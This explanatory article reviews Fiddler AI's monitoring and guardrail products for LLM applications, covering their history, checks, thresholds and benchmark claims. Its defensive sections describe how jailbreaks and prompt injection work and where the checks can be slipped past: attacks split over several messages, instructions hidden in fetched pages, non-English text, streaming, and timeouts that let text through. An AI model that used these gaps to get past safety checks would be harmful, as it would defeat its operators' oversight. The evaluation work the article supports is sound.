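# Fiddler AI's monitoring and guardrail products for generative AI

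## How Fiddler moved from monitoring predictions to scoring generated text

Fiddler AI is a software company in Palo Alto, California, that sells tools for monitoring AI systems in use. Its first products monitored predictive models, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will default or a customer will leave. Since 2023 it has also sold software for applications that run on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. This software scores users' prompts and the model's responses, and it can block bad text before it reaches anyone. Small language models that Fiddler trains for this purpose do much of the scoring. Fiddler first sold them as Trust Models and renamed them Centor Models in May 2026.

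### Monitoring predictive models

Krishna Gade and Amit Paka started Fiddler in 2018. Gade had come from Facebook, where, according to The American Bazaar, he led the work on explaining to users why a post appeared in their news feed. Fiddler's early product was half explanation and half monitoring. In an announcement that CIO Influence carried, Gade described a system that "continuously monitors models and unlocks the AI black box with explainability." By February 2023 the trade name for this was model performance management, and AIwire (2023) reported that Fiddler had begun offering a free 14-day trial.

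A bank's credit model, for example, receives a fixed set of numbers about an applicant and returns a probability of default. The bank can't work out how often the model was right until it learns who repaid, which may take a year or more. In the meantime, monitoring software looks for drift, a change in the data that suggests recent applicants differ from those the model was trained on. One standard measure is the population stability index. It divides an input such as income into bins, takes the share of past applicants (q) and recent ones (p) in each bin, and adds up (p − q) × ln(p / q) over all the bins. Two identical populations give zero. Fiddler AI's *Product Releases* (2026) shows that Fiddler still computes this index, with ten equal bins by default. An explanation, by contrast, estimates how much each input pushed the result of a single decision up or down.

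Very little of this carries over to a chatbot, because a customer's question has many acceptable answers and no correct one arrives later for comparison. Older text measures such as BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR count how far a response overlaps with a reference answer. Fiddler offers these too, but somebody has to write the reference answers, which live traffic doesn't include. *Fiddler LLM Enrichments Framework for LLM Monitoring*, a 2024 company post, argues that a response can be good in one context and wrong in another, so a simple accuracy figure isn't enough. The alternative is to ask narrower questions that don't need a reference answer, such as whether a response is rude or whether it sticks to the document the model was given.

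### The terms

This kind of work is called LLM observability. It involves recording and scoring an LLM application's inputs and outputs so that engineers can find and trace faults. Datadog, a much larger seller of application monitoring software, also announced LLM observability features in August 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Datadog announces LLM observability tools and its first generative AI assistant* (2023).

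Observability works on a record of what has already happened, but a guardrail scores a prompt or response while the application is running, so that the application can block or change the text. A check's threshold is the score at which it fails.

A hallucination is a statement that a model makes up and presents as fact. Fiddler's usual example is the New York lawyer who used ChatGPT for research and received six invented sources. Checking whether every statement is true is hard, so Fiddler measures faithfulness, which is whether the source text supplied with a response supports it. This suits retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where the application fetches documents and gives them to the model as the basis for its answer. But a response can be faithful to an outdated document and still be wrong, and a true statement fails if the document does not mention it. The measure also would not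 have helped the lawyer much, because when someone asks a chatbot a question without supplying source text, there is nothing to compare the answer with.

Hostile users may try prompt injection, which is text that plants instructions the model should not follow, or a jailbreak, which is text meant to make the model break its own rules. The two can be hard to tell apart. For example, a user talked a car dealership's chatbot into selling a truck for one dollar and calling the offer legally binding. Fiddler classifies this as a jailbreak, but it could equally be called prompt injection. Privacy checks look for personally identifiable information (PII), such as names and account numbers, and for protected health information (PHI).

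The common way to score generated text is LLM-as-a-judge, in which a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 is given the text and instructions for grading it. Fiddler also started with this method.

### From drift to judgment, 2023–2024

Fiddler first extended its drift monitoring to text in early 2023, using embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a passage, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Fiddler sorted the embeddings into clusters and measured how traffic shifted among them. A support team could use this to notice that customers had started asking about something new, but not to judge whether the answers were any good.

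The Fiddler Auditor, an open-source tool, tested the robustness of a language model's answers, but only before launch. Fiddler demonstrated this kind of testing in a webinar on May 23, 2023, where it also announced its support for LLMs (Fiddler AI, *Product Webinar*, 2023). Fiddler AI's *Introducing Fiddler Auditor* describes the method. One language model paraphrases a prompt several ways without changing its meaning, and the model under test answers the original and all the paraphrases. The Auditor then compares those answers with a reference answer, if there is one, or with each other. In Fiddler's demonstration, an OpenAI model gave the desired answer to just one of five reworded prompts. All five reworded a single prompt that Fiddler chose, so the result illustrates the method but is weak evidence about the model.

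Fiddler presented the Auditor as the pre-launch part of its LLM product, and the tool already used language models to help test other language models. But it never monitored live traffic. For live monitoring, customers in mid-2023 got dashboards of cost, latency and toxicity, and the toxicity score used methods from Hugging Face, a public library of models, according to Fiddler AI's *Fiddler Introduces End-to-End Workflow for Robust Generative AI*.

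*Release Notes* (Basil, Cartacio and Sharma, 2024) gives dates for the next steps. On October 19, 2023, Fiddler added a model type for LLMs and automatic scores for toxicity, PII and hallucination, though customers had to ask for access. On January 30, 2024, it opened a test version of enrichments, its term for scores or labels that the platform adds to each logged prompt or response as new columns. Teams can chart these columns or use them to trigger alerts. The first batch covered PII, sentiment, embeddings and text statistics such as length, but did not assess whether answers were correct.

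On March 19, 2024, Fiddler added scores for faithfulness, answer relevance, coherence and conciseness. In *Enrichments (beta)*, the company told customers that all four required them to supply their own OpenAI key and that the calls might add delay. OpenAI's model generated the scores, and Fiddler provided the set-up and charts.

Six weeks later, on May 2, Fiddler released an early version of "airgapped" enrichments for customers whose data must stay on their own premises. Scores that depend on a call to OpenAI can't run on an air-gapped network because it has no internet connection.

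Fiddler AI's *Selecting Enrichments*, part of the documentation for release 24.11 (August 2024), shows the move to scoring generated text. The list, which was still current that September, includes faithfulness twice, scored once by an OpenAI model and once by a "Fiddler Fast Trust Model."

| What computed the score | Scores in the August 2024 list |
|---|---|
| OpenAI model | Faithfulness, answer relevance, conciseness, coherence, toxicity |
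| Fiddler's own Trust Models | Faithfulness; safety in ten categories, including jailbreaking |
| No LLM | PII, profanity, banned keywords, pattern matching, topic, language, sentiment, text statistics, overlap with a reference answer |

It is doubtful that the toxicity score depended on OpenAI. Elsewhere in its documentation, Fiddler describes the score as the output of a fine-tuned RoBERTa model, a small open text classifier, and the March release notes don't list an OpenAI key as a requirement for it. The other four scores certainly depended on OpenAI. Fiddler now had a replacement for one of them, and it kept selling both.

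### Why build small models

Fiddler's main argument against using a general-purpose model as a judge is that it wastes capacity. A model that can write poetry and debug code has far more capacity than it needs to answer a yes-or-no question about one paragraph, and the excess makes every call slower and more expensive. A small model trained only on this question can answer faster and run next to the application. Fiddler adds that its service isn't subject to another company's rate limits and outages. The size of the savings needs to be measured, and Fiddler's own figures are generous.

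Fiddler AI's marketing oversimplifies the privacy argument. Its *AI Observability Should Address Security Requirements — Not Introduce Them* promises metrics from inside the customer's own cloud with no external calls. That can be true of the Trust Models, but Fiddler AI's handbook also describes the service as running in infrastructure that Fiddler manages. A customer who buys it that way is still sending its text to an outside company, Fiddler instead of OpenAI. A bank that cares about this has to ask where the models will run, and it has to check each score separately because some scores still rely on external LLMs.

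The customer gives up flexibility. A general judge can check for something new if the customer writes a new prompt, but a small model checks only for what it was trained on, so the customer has to wait for Fiddler to update it. The release notes list several such updates. Until one on November 4, 2025, the safety model raised too many false alarms over ordinary talk about cryptocurrency, which is a nuisance for a financial firm. The same update added a category for role-play, where a user tells the model to adopt a persona. An earlier 2025 update improved the faithfulness model on what Fiddler called "off-label" tasks, such as chat exchanges and turning structured data into prose. Chat is a common use of language models, so a buyer has reason to ask which tasks count as on-label.

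### Guardrails, agents and a new name, 2025–2026

In 2024 Fiddler gave the system that runs these models its own name, the Trust Service. The company called it the industry's first solution for scoring and monitoring LLM applications, and The American Bazaar repeated the description. Read broadly, the claim can't be right, given Datadog's announcement the year before.

Fiddler Guardrails launched separately from the Trust Service, and later. Gade announced it in late January 2025, and Fiddler AI's *Introducing Fiddler Guardrails* dates the Trust Service to "last year." The two share their models, and the web address for the new safety guardrail at first carried the name of the old safety enrichment. The main change was that scoring now happened while the user waited, whereas a slow monitoring score only delays a chart update. A small model was mainly a way to save money in monitoring, but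 speed became close to a requirement for a guardrail that checks every message.

The first version covered faithfulness and the ten safety categories. Detection of PII followed later in 2025.

That spring Fiddler also integrated its guardrails into NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software for running several such checks around one application. In an earlier integration, NeMo did the checking and Fiddler kept the records. Now Fiddler's models did the checking inside NeMo. The announcement, Fiddler AI's *Fiddler Guardrails Now Native to NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails*, is undated, but Fiddler presented the NVIDIA integration in a webinar on April 24, 2025 (Fiddler AI, *Industry's Fastest Guardrails + Integrations with AWS SageMaker AI and NVIDIA*, 2025). The announcement also introduced a 14-day free trial with 200 requests a day, which is enough to try a few hundred difficult examples but far too few to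 test the service under load.

By July 2025 Fiddler AI was listing a product for agents, which are LLM applications that carry out a task in several steps and use other software to do it. Because a single prompt and response doesn't describe what an agent did, Fiddler records a trace, a tree of every model call and tool call, and attaches scores to the branches. Since December 16, 2025, each new application has come with the safety check switched on. The company raised $30 million in January 2026, and Fiddler AI's *Fiddler Raises $30M Series C to Power the Control Plane for AI Agents* (2026) described it as a future "control plane" for agents.

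Fiddler also returned to using general-purpose LLMs as judges, though it may never have stopped, since the NeMo announcement already described the Trust Service as using OpenAI's models alongside Fiddler's own. On November 18, 2025, Fiddler let customers build judges from any LLM they chose, and it began to retire its old toxicity score in favor of these judges. On February 10, 2026, it released three judge-based scores for RAG applications, including a second kind of faithfulness score that returns a yes or no with written reasons. The Trust Model version stayed in place for guardrails. This split seems sensible because guardrails run while a customer is in the middle of a chat, whereas an engineer investigating a past failure can wait a few seconds for an explanation. But "faithfulness" in Fiddler's product now refers to two different measurements, and a buyer can infer little about one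 from a result for the other.

On May 19, 2026, Fiddler renamed Fast Safety, Fast Faithfulness and Fast PII to Centor Safety, Centor Faithfulness and Centor PII. The identifiers in customers' code kept the old "ftl" prefix, so the change broke nothing. According to Fiddler AI's *Fiddler Centor Models*, the company now offers the models for "complex reasoning" as well as quick checks, and customers can run their own judges alongside them. The guardrails have also expanded beyond chatbots. With release 26.30, which follows a version scheduled for November 24, 2026, they can check what programmers send to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and what it sends back, according to Fiddler AI's *Product Releases*.

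## Setting up the checks: what is scored, blocked and recorded

A team first has to decide whether a failed check should block the text or only show up in the monitoring. The choice can differ between checks. For instance, a team can block leaked card numbers but only chart rudeness.

Fiddler's documentation treats blocking and monitoring as separate uses. In November 2026, Fiddler's *Guardrails* still described the guardrail thresholds as more sensitive than those for monitoring. That makes sense for dangerous requests, because a missed one does its harm immediately. But false alarms also do more harm in a guardrail, where they turn away a customer, than on a chart, where they waste a minute of an engineer's time. The difference has shrunk: faithfulness now has a default threshold of 0.5 in both uses, and Fiddler's December guide no longer mentions a difference.

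A guardrail call is an ordinary web request. The team creates a key in Fiddler's settings, and the application sends its text to a separate web address for each check. With a direct call, Fiddler only returns results, so the team's own code has to compare them with a threshold and then block the text, edit it or pass it on.

### The four checks

| Check | What the application sends | What comes back | Default rule |
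|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | One piece of text | 11 scores from 0 to 1 | Fails at 0.5 or above |
| Faithfulness | A response and its source text | One score from 0 to 1 | Fails below 0.5 |
| PII and PHI | One piece of text | Each item found, with its type, position and confidence score | Items above 0.1 count |
| Secrets | One piece of text | Each item found, with its type and position | Every item counts |

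The safety check scores a single piece of text, such as a user's message or a model's response, in eleven categories: illegal, hateful, harassing, racist, sexist, violent, sexual, harmful, unethical, jailbreaking and roleplaying. Prompt injection has no separate score, and Fiddler's *LLM Observability Metrics Reference* includes it under jailbreaking.

The model scores only the text it receives. If a user spreads an attack over five harmless-looking messages and the application sends them one at a time, each may pass. An instruction hidden in a web page that the application fetches will also get through unless the application sends the page to the model for scoring. According to Fiddler, the guardrails support only English, so a help desk that also answers in Spanish needs another tool for those chats.

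The faithfulness check takes a response and the context, meaning the source text that should support it. Fiddler's API reference defines the faithfulness score as the factual consistency between the two, and the guide states that 0 means unfaithful and 1 means faithful, so a high score is good. The score is easily misread because the API reference first explains that a higher score means more confidence that the text belongs to the target class, and gives hallucination as an example of such a class. A team that takes a high faithfulness score to mean hallucination will block its good answers and send out the invented ones.

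Fiddler's sample call suggests that the check can be strict. The context describes the Yorkshire Terrier as a small terrier bred to catch rats and the Cavalier King Charles Spaniel as a small spaniel classed as a toy dog. The response calls both small breeds of companion dogs, and it fails with a score of 0.194. Most readers would accept that description, but the context never mentions companion dogs. One example can't show how strict the model is in general, but teams can expect some reasonable answers to fail.

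The request has no field for the user's question, so an accurate summary of the wrong section of a policy passes. A response faithful to a false document also passes. For logged RAG traffic, Fiddler offers separate scores for whether the answer addresses the question and whether the retrieved text is relevant to it.

The PII and PHI check returns the position of each item, so the application can remove a phone number and keep the rest of the message. Its default list has 13 types, including names, email addresses, credit card numbers and Social Security numbers. A team that also needs passport, bank account or tax numbers has to request the full list of 28. Health information has its own setting with seven types, such as medications and medical conditions. In January 2026 Fiddler's *Guardrails API Reference* included medical record numbers among the health types, but the current list doesn't,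 so a hospital would have to define them as a custom type.

The detection of names needs particular testing. In Fiddler's sample, the text gives Jane Smith's email address, office address and phone number, and the result lists all three but not her name. The sample may be out of date, but Fiddler's *LiteLLM Guardrails*, which covers a different way of calling the same check, also warns that personal names may get through at that method's default threshold.

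The PII enrichment for logged traffic is separate from the similarly named guardrail. It uses Presidio, an open-source detector from Microsoft, and supports 32 types of information, including national identifiers from Australia, India, Singapore and the UK. The same message can therefore pass the guardrail and show up as a leak on the dashboard, or the reverse, even when both tools are working correctly. A team that wants consistent results can now run Fiddler's own PII model on logged traffic as well.

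Secret detection looks for credentials such as API keys and access tokens. It uses fixed rules to match text against about 42 known formats, so there is no threshold to set. The other three checks use a Trust Model instead. Secret detection labels a string "Possible Secret" if it looks like a credential but matches no known format. It would presumably miss a password made of ordinary words.

### Choosing thresholds

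A team can apply one threshold to the highest of the 11 safety scores, so that a text fails if max(s₁, …, s₁₁) ≥ t, or set a threshold for each dimension, so that it fails if any sᵢ ≥ tᵢ. One threshold is simpler, and Fiddler automatically records the highest score for logged traffic. Separate thresholds suit an application with an unusual subject. For example, a publisher of crime fiction might raise the threshold for violence to 0.9 and leave jailbreaking at 0.5. With a single threshold, it would have to block many of its own stories or raise the threshold for every other dimension too.

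Until release 26.13, Fiddler recommended a safety threshold of 0.1. It then recalibrated the scores so that 0.5 suits all 11 dimensions, and it warns that a team that upgrades but keeps 0.1 will block harmless text. In Fiddler's guide, a message from someone who promises to be "wreaking havoc upon the world" scores 0.119 for harm, which failed under the old threshold and passes under the new one. The guide's scores probably come from the older model, because Fiddler's documentation had the same ones in May 2026, when the recommended threshold was still 0.1. NVIDIA's *Fiddler Guardrails Integration*, the instructions for using the checks inside NeMo, has an example with thresholds of 0.2 for safety and 0.3 for faithfulness. With the current models, a team that copied those values would get a stricter safety check and a laxer faithfulness check than Fiddler advises.

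This happens because the two scores run in opposite directions. Lowering the threshold blocks more text for safety but less for faithfulness, so Fiddler's general advice that a lower threshold catches more problems holds for safety and PII but not for faithfulness.

Fiddler recommends starting with the defaults, watching for missed cases and false alarms, and adjusting gradually. Missed cases are harder to count because they trigger no alert. For faithfulness, Fiddler suggests tuning the threshold on labeled data, which also works for the other scores. People mark a few hundred real examples as good or bad, and the team tests several thresholds on them. For safety, Fiddler also suggests reviewing text that scores between 0.3 and 0.5, even though it falls below the threshold.

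### When a check can't finish

A check may time out, return an error or reject a text that is too long. The application then has no score and must either let the text through unchecked (failing open) or block it (failing closed).

The length limits used to be public, at least for the free trial. In January 2026, the trial accepted up to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) for each of the safety and PII checks. The faithfulness check accepted up to 3,500 tokens of context and a response of up to 350 tokens, or roughly 260 English words, so longer answers didn't fit. Each check was also limited to two requests a second.

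Fiddler no longer sets a fixed request rate for customers' deployments, where capacity depends on the hardware. It still limits text length but no longer publishes the limits. An overlong text produces HTTP error 413, and the customer has to ask Fiddler's support staff for the limit. The application can split a long text and check the pieces, which is fairly safe for PII. For faithfulness, splitting the response is safer than splitting the context, because a true sentence will fail if the passage that supports it is in another piece.

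Some companies route their LLM traffic through a gateway, a program between the application and the model that can call Fiddler directly. Fiddler's integrations with two gateways, LiteLLM and AgentGateway, check only for PII and secrets. A team that uses them has to call the safety and faithfulness checks another way.

The default behavior when a check fails depends on the route. According to NVIDIA's instructions, an API failure won't block inputs in NeMo. As of November 2026, LiteLLM rejected a request if it couldn't reach Fiddler. But if it reached Fiddler and the check then ran past its 12-second limit, the text went through, because Fiddler still returned a normal success code. A team can change this with the `failure_mode` setting. Fiddler's *AgentGateway Guardrails* listed rejecting the request as the default in December 2026, whereas an earlier version in August listed letting the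 text through. Because these defaults change, a team should set the behavior explicitly and test it by deliberately cutting the connection.

Both gateway integrations scan at most 50,000 characters per request by default. AgentGateway rejects longer requests unless the team chooses otherwise. With LiteLLM, Fiddler scans the newest messages first, and by default, older messages that don't fit go to the model unscanned.

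Streaming leaves a bigger gap. Many chatbots display a response word by word as the model writes it, so the customer has already read it by the time a check on the full response finishes. With LiteLLM's default settings, the customer's program receives the entire response and then an error message. AgentGateway has an option to check the stream in small batches, which can block text but can't redact it. Fiddler advises turning streaming off for reliable enforcement, but then the customer sees nothing until the full response has been written and checked.

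A company may also need to explain later why it blocked something. After a direct call, the only record is the result that Fiddler sends back, so the application has to log it. With the LiteLLM and Kong gateways, the decision can appear in Fiddler's interface if the team sets up tracing. Decisions made through the AgentGateway or Portkey gateways leave no record in Fiddler.

### A refund chatbot

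Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery. A customer tells its chatbot that her kettle arrived 40 days ago, asks for her money back and gives her email address. Fiddler recommends safety and PII checks on messages to a chatbot, and faithfulness and PII checks on its replies. The scores in this example are made up.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out (made-up scores) | What the application does |
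|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check | Customer's message | Highest of the 11 scores is 0.02 | Continues, since 0.02 is below 0.5 |
| PII check | Customer's message | One email address, confidence 0.98 | Replaces the address with a placeholder |
| Document search, without Fiddler | Customer's question | Policy that allows returns within 30 days | Gives the policy to the model |
| Drafting, without Fiddler | Question and policy | Draft that promises a refund because returns are open for 60 days | Holds the draft back |
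| Faithfulness check | Draft as response, policy as context | 0.07 | Blocks the draft, since 0.07 is below 0.5 |
| PII check | Draft | Nothing found | Changes nothing |

Only comparing the draft with the policy reveals the problem. A safety check would have missed it, because a polite false promise isn't hateful, violent or illegal.

The application now needs something else to send. It could ask the model for a second draft and check that too, quote the policy word for word, or pass the customer to an employee. If the faithfulness check times out, sending the unchecked draft could cost the shop the price of a kettle each time. Quoting the policy is a good fallback here too, because it costs little and can't introduce a made-up refund period.

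Now suppose the document search had returned last year's policy, which did allow 60 days. The same draft would agree with its context and might score 0.96. Every check would pass, and the customer would get a promise the shop no longer honors.

### Records of what an agent did

To find that error, an engineer has to know which document the chatbot used. Fiddler's tracing for agents records this kind of detail. Fiddler arranges the records in five levels, which for the shop might look like this:

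- Application: the shop's whole support assistant.
- Session: one customer's conversation.
- Agent: the part that handles refunds, which may work next to another that tracks deliveries.
- Trace: everything the refund agent did to answer one request.
- Span: a single step, such as the document search, the order lookup or a call to the model.

According to Fiddler's *Agentic Observability*, an engineer can open any span to see its inputs, outputs and duration, and which step it belonged to. In the refund case, the output of the search span would contain last year's policy. A trace can also reveal faults that don't show in the final text. For example, the agent might have called the payment system three times, or issued the refund before it looked up the order. Fiddler displays the same records as a timeline and as a hierarchy that shows which step led to which.

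A trace doesn't show that the old policy is wrong, though. A relevance score for the retrieved text probably wouldn't either, since even an old refund policy is relevant to a question about refunds. Somebody has to know that the policy has changed, or the team has to build a test for it.

Fiddler runs such tests on traces through Evaluator Rules, which replace enrichments for scoring live traffic in its newest guide. According to Fiddler, when a new span matches a rule's filters, the system copies the chosen fields into an evaluator, either Fiddler's own or an LLM judge the customer has configured, and stores the result. A rule can also run on past data, so a shop that discovers the mistake in June could look for other customers who got the same promise in May. Judging every span with an LLM can get expensive, so some customers are testing an option from Fiddler that scores only a sample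 but still keeps every trace.

Agents also make blocking harder, because they pass text to other software as well as to people. If the check finds an email address in an agent's instruction to send an email, replacing the address with a placeholder would stop the email from reaching its recipient. Fiddler's LiteLLM integration therefore blocks the whole request in such cases. AgentGateway passes only message text to Fiddler, so Fiddler doesn't check the instructions an agent gives to its tools on that route.

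How much a trace contains depends on how the team connects its application. Fiddler accepts records in OpenTelemetry, an open standard for trace data. Its software kit collects these records automatically from agents built with LangGraph, a popular framework, but a team with its own framework has to write the recording code. If that code saves the text of the retrieved policy without its file name or date, the engineer will see a policy that allows 60 days, with no sign that it is last year's.

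## Testing the claims about accuracy, speed and cost

Fiddler presents its Trust Models as more accurate, faster and cheaper than the alternatives. Its main evidence for accuracy is a comparison it ran itself in April 2025.

### The April 2025 benchmark

Fiddler AI's *Enterprise Guardrails Benchmarks Analysis* (2025) covers the Trust Models and four alternatives: Amazon Bedrock's guardrails, Azure AI Content Safety, OpenAI's Moderation endpoint, and Ragas, an open-source toolkit for scoring RAG answers, which used GPT-4o as the judge. Fiddler tested them on random subsets of public datasets, each with equal numbers of good and bad examples. Fiddler says none of the examples appear in its training data. It sent each request from close to the service being tested to limit network delay.

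Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of bad texts that the check catches, and F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad text gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one. Prices are for 1,000 "text units" of about 1,000 characters each.

| Check | System | Best F1 | AUC | Latency | Price |
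|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Fiddler | 0.94 | 0.98 | 105 ms | $0.021 |
| | Bedrock | 0.92 | – | 260 ms | $0.15 |
| | Azure | 0.87 | – | 165 ms | $0.38 |
| Toxicity | Fiddler | 0.91 | 0.96 | 120 ms | $0.014 |
| | Bedrock | 0.88 | – | 260 ms | $0.15 |
| | Azure | 0.77 | – | 165 ms | $0.38 |
| | OpenAI Moderation | 0.88 | 0.94 | 200 ms | $0.042 |
| Faithfulness | Fiddler | 0.84 | 0.89 | 120 ms | $0.014 |
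| | Bedrock | 0.80 | – | 260 ms | $0.10 |
| | Azure | 0.74 | – | 165 ms | $0.38 |
| | Ragas with GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.82 | 8,200 ms | $0.04 |

Fiddler scores highest in every comparison, but its lead over Bedrock on jailbreaks is only 0.02. A gap that small could be chance on a few hundred examples but would be reliable on tens of thousands. Fiddler names neither the datasets nor their sizes, so a reader can't tell which applies. A check that flags every text in a balanced dataset gets an F1 of 0.67, so a faithfulness score of 0.74 is poor and Fiddler's 0.84 is decent.

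Using "best F1", the highest F1 a system reaches at any threshold, probably helps Fiddler a little. The Trust Models return continuous scores, so Fiddler could pick from hundreds of thresholds the one that happened to suit these examples. Bedrock and Azure returned only low, medium or high, which left only a few possible thresholds. Fiddler can fairly answer that customers benefit from finer scores too, because they can tune their own thresholds. But a stricter test would choose the threshold on one set of examples and measure F1 on another.

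AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it compares two systems more cleanly when both produce continuous scores. By AUC, Fiddler leads OpenAI slightly on toxicity (0.96 to 0.94) and leads Ragas by more on faithfulness (0.89 to 0.82).

Fiddler's price comparison with OpenAI is wrong. Fiddler advertises that it charges half the price of the Moderation endpoint, which OpenAI has long offered to developers at no charge. The documentation for Hadrian, software that can use the endpoint as a guardrail, also describes it as free. The endpoint is a classifier that scores text in fixed categories of harm and takes no grading instructions, so it resembles Fiddler's own safety model more than it resembles GPT-4o with a prompt. Yet Fiddler classifies it as LLM-as-a-judge and recommends it for tasks that need reasoning.

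Some of Fiddler's figures also contradict each other:

- It claims response times under 100 ms for every check, but its results range from 105 to 120 ms.
- It claims 2.2 times Azure's speed on faithfulness, but 165 ms against 120 ms is about 1.4 times.
- It prices toxicity at $0.014 in the results and at $0.021 in a worked example.

The toxicity mismatch looks like a copying error. The toxicity results list 120 ms and $0.014, the same as the faithfulness figures. Fiddler's advertised ratios for toxicity, such as 7 times cheaper than Bedrock, work only with the jailbreak figures of 105 ms and $0.021. Toxicity and jailbreak detection would plausibly share those figures, since one call to the safety model returns both scores. None of these slips changes the ranking.

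In the worked example, a financial company checks a billion text units a year and pays $18,200 with Fiddler, $130,000 with Bedrock or $380,000 with Azure. Fiddler notes that these totals leave out platform fees. Bedrock would be cheaper if the company had to buy Fiddler's platform just to get the guardrails and the subscription cost more than $111,800 a year.

The accuracy figures are also out of date. On June 30, 2026, Fiddler released a new safety model, which it says catches significantly more jailbreaks and raises fewer false alarms over technical jargon and role-play. The 0.94 describes an older model. The announcement gives no numbers for the new one, so buyers have no published accuracy figure for it.

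### False alarms in ordinary traffic

Half the examples in the benchmark were bad. In most applications attacks are rare, and that changes what an F1 of 0.94 means.

Suppose precision and recall are both 0.94 on a test set of 100 attacks and 100 harmless requests. The check catches 94 attacks and wrongly flags 6 harmless requests, a false-positive rate of 6%. If an application then receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks, the check still catches 94 attacks but also flags 594 of the 9,900 harmless requests. Only 94 of the 688 alarms, or about 14%, are real. With the same model, F1 falls from 0.94 to 0.24.

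In general, if a share *b* of requests are attacks, recall is *r* and the false-positive rate is *f*:

precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

For half the alarms to be real in this example, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 6% to just under 1%.

Fiddler could reasonably answer that customers can raise the threshold, and an AUC of 0.98 suggests that doing so would remove many false alarms before it let many attacks through. The harmless examples in a jailbreak dataset may also look more like attacks than ordinary customer questions do, in which case the real false-positive rate would be lower. But it could be higher for a company whose customers write about unusual subjects, as Fiddler's earlier trouble with cryptocurrency showed. AUC averages over all thresholds, so it doesn't show how many attacks the check catches at a false-positive rate of, say, 0.5%, which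 is what a buyer needs to know.

Running several checks adds to the problem. In *Implementing AI Guardrails*, Splunk calculates that five checks, each 90% accurate, would together block 41% of legitimate traffic (1 − 0.9⁵), and recommends keeping the combined false-positive rate below 2%. The calculation assumes the checks make mistakes independently. In practice, the same unusual message may trigger several checks, which would lower the total, but a single check with a 6% false-positive rate already exceeds Splunk's limit.

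Fiddler is also testing a way to improve accuracy on difficult cases. It says that since release 26.22, some customers have had access to a version of the safety evaluator that passes new or possibly unsafe inputs to a larger model hosted by Fiddler. This design is sensible, but the small model's speed and price won't apply to those inputs, which matter most.

### Independent evidence and a buyer's own test

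No independent test of Fiddler's guardrails appears to have been published. Outsiders can't download the Trust Models and test them freely, as they can with open models. Independent rankings exist for other products, including GuardBench, which IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* describes as the first third-party measure of guardrail models. IBM's models held six of the top ten places, so IBM had a reason to publicize the ranking.

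Research on other guardrails suggests where to look for weaknesses in Fiddler's. Pakzad's *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026) describes work at Mozilla.ai on chatbot answers for refugees and asylum seekers. The team wrote guardrail policies in English and Farsi and had language models apply them. The guardrails' scores differed between the English and Farsi versions of the same policy. The guardrails also often approved claims they had no way to check, such as that an aid organization existed.

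The team then let the guardrails search the web. When 35 people compared guardrails with and without search, 90% of the verdicts were the same, but in one case the search revealed a factual error that the text-only version had missed. These guardrails were general models following written policies, so the results don't measure Fiddler's accuracy. But Fiddler's faithfulness check is also text-only, so it has the same limitation.

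A buyer can find out more by testing on its own traffic:

1. Run the check for a week or two without blocking anything. Have people review every alarm, along with a random sample of the messages that passed.
2. Add known attacks, including some written for this particular application, because a normal week contains too few to measure recall.
3. Choose the threshold on half of the examples and measure the results on the other half.
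4. Put a rival product through the same test with the same examples.

The sample of harmless messages has to be large. If a check raises no false alarms on 300 of them, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 99 wrongly flagged requests in the example above.

The buyer also needs to know how the application performs without a guardrail. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* is a useful example of such a test. NVIDIA wrote 215 test conversations for a company chatbot, each with a desired response, and graded the results with an LLM judge and human review. The chatbot's own instructions handled 75% of policy violations. Adding three of NVIDIA's checks raised this to 99%, so the checks accounted for only 24 percentage points. A buyer should also measure false alarms, which NVIDIA's published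 results don't include.

Red Hat's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) explains how to run such tests on guardrails in NeMo, using ready-made benchmarks for toxicity and for prompt injection and jailbreaks. Since Fiddler's checks work inside NeMo, a team should be able to test them this way. These benchmarks are good for comparing products, but they can't measure the false-alarm rate on a company's own messages.

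### Under 80 milliseconds?

Fiddler now advertises guardrails that respond in under 80 ms. The figure is under 100 ms in its FAQ and about 100 to 300 ms of added latency in its quick-start guide. Its main guide specifies only "sub-second latency" for checks that use a Trust Model.

The best explanation is that these figures measure different things. The 80 ms may be the time the model takes to score a text, while the 100 to 300 ms may include the trip across the network. Fiddler says in its FAQ that latency is lowest when the application and the Fiddler service are inside the same network, and that surges in use can cause delays. That's reasonable, but the user waits for both the scoring and the network trip. Network distance doesn't explain the 2025 results, because Fiddler sent those requests from nearby and still measured 105 to 120 ms.

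Fiddler doesn't state what text length or hardware it used to measure the 80 ms, or whether the figure is an average. Length matters because, in its cost calculations, Fiddler assumes that the models process text in pieces of at most 1,000 tokens and take 100 ms for each piece. At that rate, a text of 5,000 tokens would take half a second if the models processed the pieces one after another.

Based on Fiddler's figure for developers, checking both the user's message and the reply would add 200 to 600 ms. That's acceptable for most chatbots and similar to what other companies report. NVIDIA's three checks added about half a second in total. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* gives roughly 500 ms per request for guardrails based on Llama Guard, an open safety model from Meta. These tests used different texts and hardware, so they can't show which product is fastest. Fiddler claims to be the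 fastest in the industry, but its own benchmark included only four alternatives, too few to support that claim.

The slowest responses matter more to a buyer than the average, so a team should measure response times from its own servers at its busiest hour and look at the time within which 99% of checks finish.

### The "Evaluation Trust Tax"

Since May 2026, Fiddler's main argument on cost has been about monitoring. When a company uses an outside LLM as a judge, the LLM's provider charges for every call, a charge Fiddler calls the "Evaluation Trust Tax." According to Fiddler AI's *Total Cost of Ownership for Evaluating Agents*, scoring every trace with the Trust Models can cost up to 98% less than scoring only 10% of them with outside judges.

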